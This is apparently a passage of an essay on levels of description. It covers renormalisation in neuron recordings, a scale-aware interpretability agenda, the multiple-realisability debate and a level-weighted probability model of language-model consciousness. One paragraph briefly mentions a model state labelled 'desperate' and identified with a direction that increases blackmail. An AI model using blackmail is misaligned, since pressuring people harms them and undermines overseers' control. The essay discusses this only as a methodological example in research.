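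Renormalisation, a method from physics, doesn't require one level of detail to be the right one. Physicists average over small-scale details, rescale the result so that it is comparable with the original description, and repeat. In *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons*, Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to recordings of neurons in the mouse hippocampus. They paired the neurons whose activity was most strongly correlated, added up the activity of each pair, and repeated the process on the sums.

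If the neurons were independent, the variance of their summed activity would grow in proportion to group size, so a group of 16 would have 16 times the variance of one neuron, compared with 256 times if they were exact copies. Meshulam and colleagues found signs that the statistics of the sums follow fixed powers of group size over a roughly hundredfold range of scales. The distribution of the summed activity also seemed to approach a fixed shape other than the bell curve expected from weakly correlated neurons.

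"Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons" treats the boundary between interesting variables and mere details as arbitrary and studies what happens as that boundary moves. It presumes that no way of coarse-graining the neurons is uniquely best, but adds that truly universal features of large-scale behaviour don't depend on the choice. So the way a description changes with its level of detail could be an objective fact about a system even if no single level is the right one. The evidence for such a pattern comes from one brain region, and the paper's title describes it only as "hints".

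### What scale-aware interpretability proposes

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose using renormalisation to find the right scales for describing artificial networks. They distinguish two kinds of cutoff. An implicit cutoff is the finest detail that a network has learned to represent, given its size, data and training. An explicit cutoff is one that an interpretability tool imposes, such as the size of an SAE's dictionary. A good explicit cutoff should be no finer than the implicit one, so that the tool doesn't split features more finely than the network does.

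The proposed method would start with a set of features, a scale, one or more observables (measurable quantities such as performance on a task) and an error budget for each observable. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by how much they contribute to the observables, and a bound on the influence of everything else. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under repeated coarse-graining and irrelevant if it shrinks. A quantity that halves at every step, for example, falls to about a thousandth of its original size after ten steps.

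With the bound, a safety researcher could say that changing only the discarded features cannot alter a given behaviour by more than a stated amount. Suppose a description keeps activation *a* and drops activation *b*, which varies between −10 and 10. Setting *b* to zero changes the output *a* + 0.01*b* by at most 0.1, but it can change the output *a* + *b* by as much as 10. If we can tolerate an error of 0.5, we can drop *b* for the first output but not for the second.

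So far this is a research agenda rather than a working method. Greenspan and colleagues cite signs that networks have a natural resolution, such as directions along which activations hardly vary and gaps between the large and small values in certain measures of similarity between inputs. Their clearest example is the diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise in stages, so that the overall composition takes shape before the fine textures. The noise level provides a scale in this case, but it was built into the model by its designers.

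Greenspan and colleagues suggest several possible scales for language models, including context length, and warn that different scales need not coincide. They have not derived a scale or proved a bound for any trained language model. They propose to build both a simple model of how features combine at different scales and a general tool to do what SAEs do now. They expect guarantees to hold first in toy models and say these may weaken in realistic settings.

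They also warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour. The earlier two-neuron example shows a similar danger, because PCA kept the language but lost the answer.

Even if the programme succeeded completely, it wouldn't establish one right level of detail. Greenspan and colleagues don't expect a single canonical coarse-graining scheme, and they define relevance relative to the scale at which someone observes or intervenes. In physics, many different schemes lead to the same large-scale theory. A similar convergence in neural networks would be strong evidence that something in the network determines the level of detail, but Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason why it must occur. The programme could instead make it more exact how the right level depends on purpose. Researchers would choose the observable and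 how much error to accept, and the network would determine which details they can safely ignore.

### One mental state in different brains

Philosophers of mind have argued about the choice of grain since the 1960s. A mental state is multiply realisable if different physical states can realise it. Hilary Putnam used this idea in 1967 against the identity theory, which holds that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he pointed to the wide variety of animals that seem capable of feeling pain. If even one kind of mental state has different physical realisations in different species, the identity theory is false. A more radical version of the idea is that one individual's brain might realise the same mental state differently at different times.

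In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1999) object that such examples are appealing because philosophers use a broad criterion to show that two mental states are the same and a fine one to show that the brain states differ. Bechtel and Mundale (1997) discuss hunger in humans and octopuses. The two species share a state if hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food. But they look for different food in different ways, so their hunger differs on a finer description. Bechtel and Mundale argue that mental states and brain states correspond one to one if we describe both at the same level of detail. Which level is appropriate depends on why we are comparing them.

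They support this with the practice of neuroscientists, who identify the same brain areas in different individuals and species despite many differences of detail. Korbinian Brodmann, whose map of the human cortex has 47 areas, studied 55 species in the early twentieth century and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Brain-imaging studies average over people whose brains differ, and the averages would show little if a function had no common location across those people.

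Kim objects in *Testing Multiple Realizability* (2002) that this evidence comes from homologous areas, which the species inherited from a common ancestor. Related animals could share a mechanism for that reason alone, even if other mechanisms would work equally well. Kim argues that the relevant evidence comes from similar traits that evolved separately.

Aizawa (2007), in *What is “the grain problem”?*, asks what a coarser brain state would be. Pain, mammalian pain and human pain form a series of narrower and narrower kinds, but it is hard to find a matching series for the brain. In the discussion that followed, Pete Mandik suggested one for vision: neural processing beyond the retina, then in one visual pathway, then in a single area of that pathway. Aizawa replied that the brain's series would also have to cover humans and octopuses together. Aizawa (2009), in *Neuroscience and multiple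 realization*, also challenged the argument from brain mapping.

Aizawa's question matters for neural networks too. "Finer" has an exact meaning when we compare two partitions of the same activation patterns, but not when we compare a list of emotion words with a partition of activations. Counting labels doesn't solve the problem, because the three closed partitions of the two-neuron network have two labels each but sort the patterns in three different ways.

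McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, consider coarsening the notion of a brain area until it includes artificial networks. For example, we could call any component responsible for planning and control "prefrontal cortex". The mental function would then always correspond to the same "area", but only because we had defined the area by its function. The area itself would be multiply realisable, so this would save the identity theory only in name.

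McGrath and Russin agree with Bechtel and Mundale that neuroscience can reveal how the mind works, but deny that this counts against multiple realisability. They compare the brain to a chess set. People can play chess with coconuts, because the game doesn't depend on what the pieces are made of. But someone working out the rules by watching could still learn from an ordinary set that the identical pieces in the front row probably all move the same way. By the same reasoning, activation patterns can be evidence about a network's coarse states even if very different patterns could realise those states elsewhere.

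### When two models or two runs share a state

Bechtel and Mundale's objection applies directly to the claim that two language models are in the same state. The table shows how the truth of that claim depends on the level of detail in each description.

| | Activations described finely | Activations described coarsely |
|---|---|---|
| Broad label, such as "afraid" | one label, many patterns | one label, one group |
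| Narrow label, such as "afraid of this overdose, in these words" | one label, one pattern | many labels, one group |

Any label that covers more than one pattern has more than one realisation, so it is no discovery that two models realise fear differently, though the top-left cell makes it seem like one. Chandaria and colleagues argue that multiple realisability, in this modest sense, is part of what it means to describe a system at a coarser grain. They distinguish it from the much stronger claim that a state can exist in any material.

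Two different prompts almost never put a model in the same state at the finest grain. So "The model was in the same state in both conversations" can usually be true only of a coarse state, and it is uninformative unless we know which partition the speaker means. To compare networks from two training runs, we also need a rule that sorts each network's patterns under the same labels.

Hollowell's comparison of Gemma with Claude supports the coarse claim that the two models share a distinction between pleasant and unpleasant, but it gives much weaker support for the finer claim that they share a state of desperation.

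For a stronger test, researchers would decide in advance how to identify the "desperate" state in each model, then check whether the two states arise in similar situations and have similar effects. If they instead called whatever direction increases blackmail "desperate", both models might share the state only by definition, just as "prefrontal cortex" can be defined to include artificial networks.

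### Theories of consciousness sorted by grain

Disagreement about the right level of detail matters more when the question is whether an AI system could be conscious. Chandaria and colleagues split Marr's implementation level into three, which gives five levels of description, and sort theories of consciousness by the level each treats as decisive.

| Level | What the description keeps | A view that treats it as decisive |
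|---|---|---|
| 1. Behavioural | inputs and outputs | analytic behaviourism |
| 2. Computational | the algorithm | computational functionalism |
| 3. Causal structure | the physical causal organisation of the hardware | integrated information theory |
| 4. Organismic | the functions of a living body | biological naturalism |
| 5. Organism and environment | the body's interaction with its surroundings | enactivism |

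The decisive or critical level is the coarsest one that keeps every difference relevant to consciousness. A coarser description could be the same for a conscious and an unconscious system, and a finer one adds only details irrelevant to consciousness.

Chandaria and colleagues use the idea to examine the philosopher John Searle's argument that simulating a brain can't produce a mind, just as simulating a hurricane doesn't make anything wet. A simulation preserves the algorithm but not the material. That leaves out what matters about a hurricane, but a simulated calculator still adds numbers. So in comparing the brain to a hurricane, Searle assumes that consciousness depends on details below the level of the algorithm, which is the point in dispute.

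They then build a probability model. For each level *i*, it estimates the probability *P*(*C*ᵢ | *E*) that a system has the organisation which theories at that level consider sufficient for consciousness, given evidence *E* about 37 indicators. The overall result is an average over the levels,

*P*(*C* | *E*) = Σ *P*(*L* = *i*) × *P*(*C*ᵢ | *E*),

where *P*(*L* = *i*) is the user's degree of belief that level *i* is the critical one.

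To illustrate the model, Chandaria and colleagues made up indicator settings for several systems. Their "optimist" credits a language model with most of the behavioural and computational indicators. Their "sceptic" accepts only that it passes conversational tests of consciousness, and attributes this to fluent imitation.

| System | Equal belief in all levels | 80% on levels 1 and 2 | 80% on levels 4 and 5 |
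|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |
| Language model, optimist | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
| Language model, sceptic | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

The optimist's result rises from about 0.1 to about 0.8 without any change in the evidence. Spreading belief equally over the five levels puts 40% on levels 1 and 2, the two coarsest, and gives 0.397, while putting 80% on those two gives 0.793. The language model must therefore score close to 1 at both levels and close to 0 at the other three, so the result nearly equals the belief that the user placed on the two coarsest levels. The choice of level makes no difference for a healthy human, who scores 1.000 at every level, or for a thermostat, which scores 0.000.

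The full range, from below 0.01 to about 0.8, also reflects the gap between the sceptic's and the optimist's readings of the evidence. Chandaria and colleagues warn that the range shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions and is not an empirical estimate of the probability that language models are conscious. The indicator settings are invented, and the tool applies the same human-based reliability figures to every system. They also acknowledge that a single critical level is an idealisation, since a theory may require conditions at several levels.

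The model assumes that evidence about a particular system can't change its user's beliefs about which level is critical. This assumption fits the argument against a privileged grain, because nothing in the language model selects the level. But it doesn't follow that the right level depends on our purpose. If there is a fact about whether a system feels anything, then some differences between systems matter to that fact and others don't, whatever we want the description for. The argument is therefore more convincing for a label like "desperate", when we use it only to predict behaviour, than for a claim that the language model suffers.
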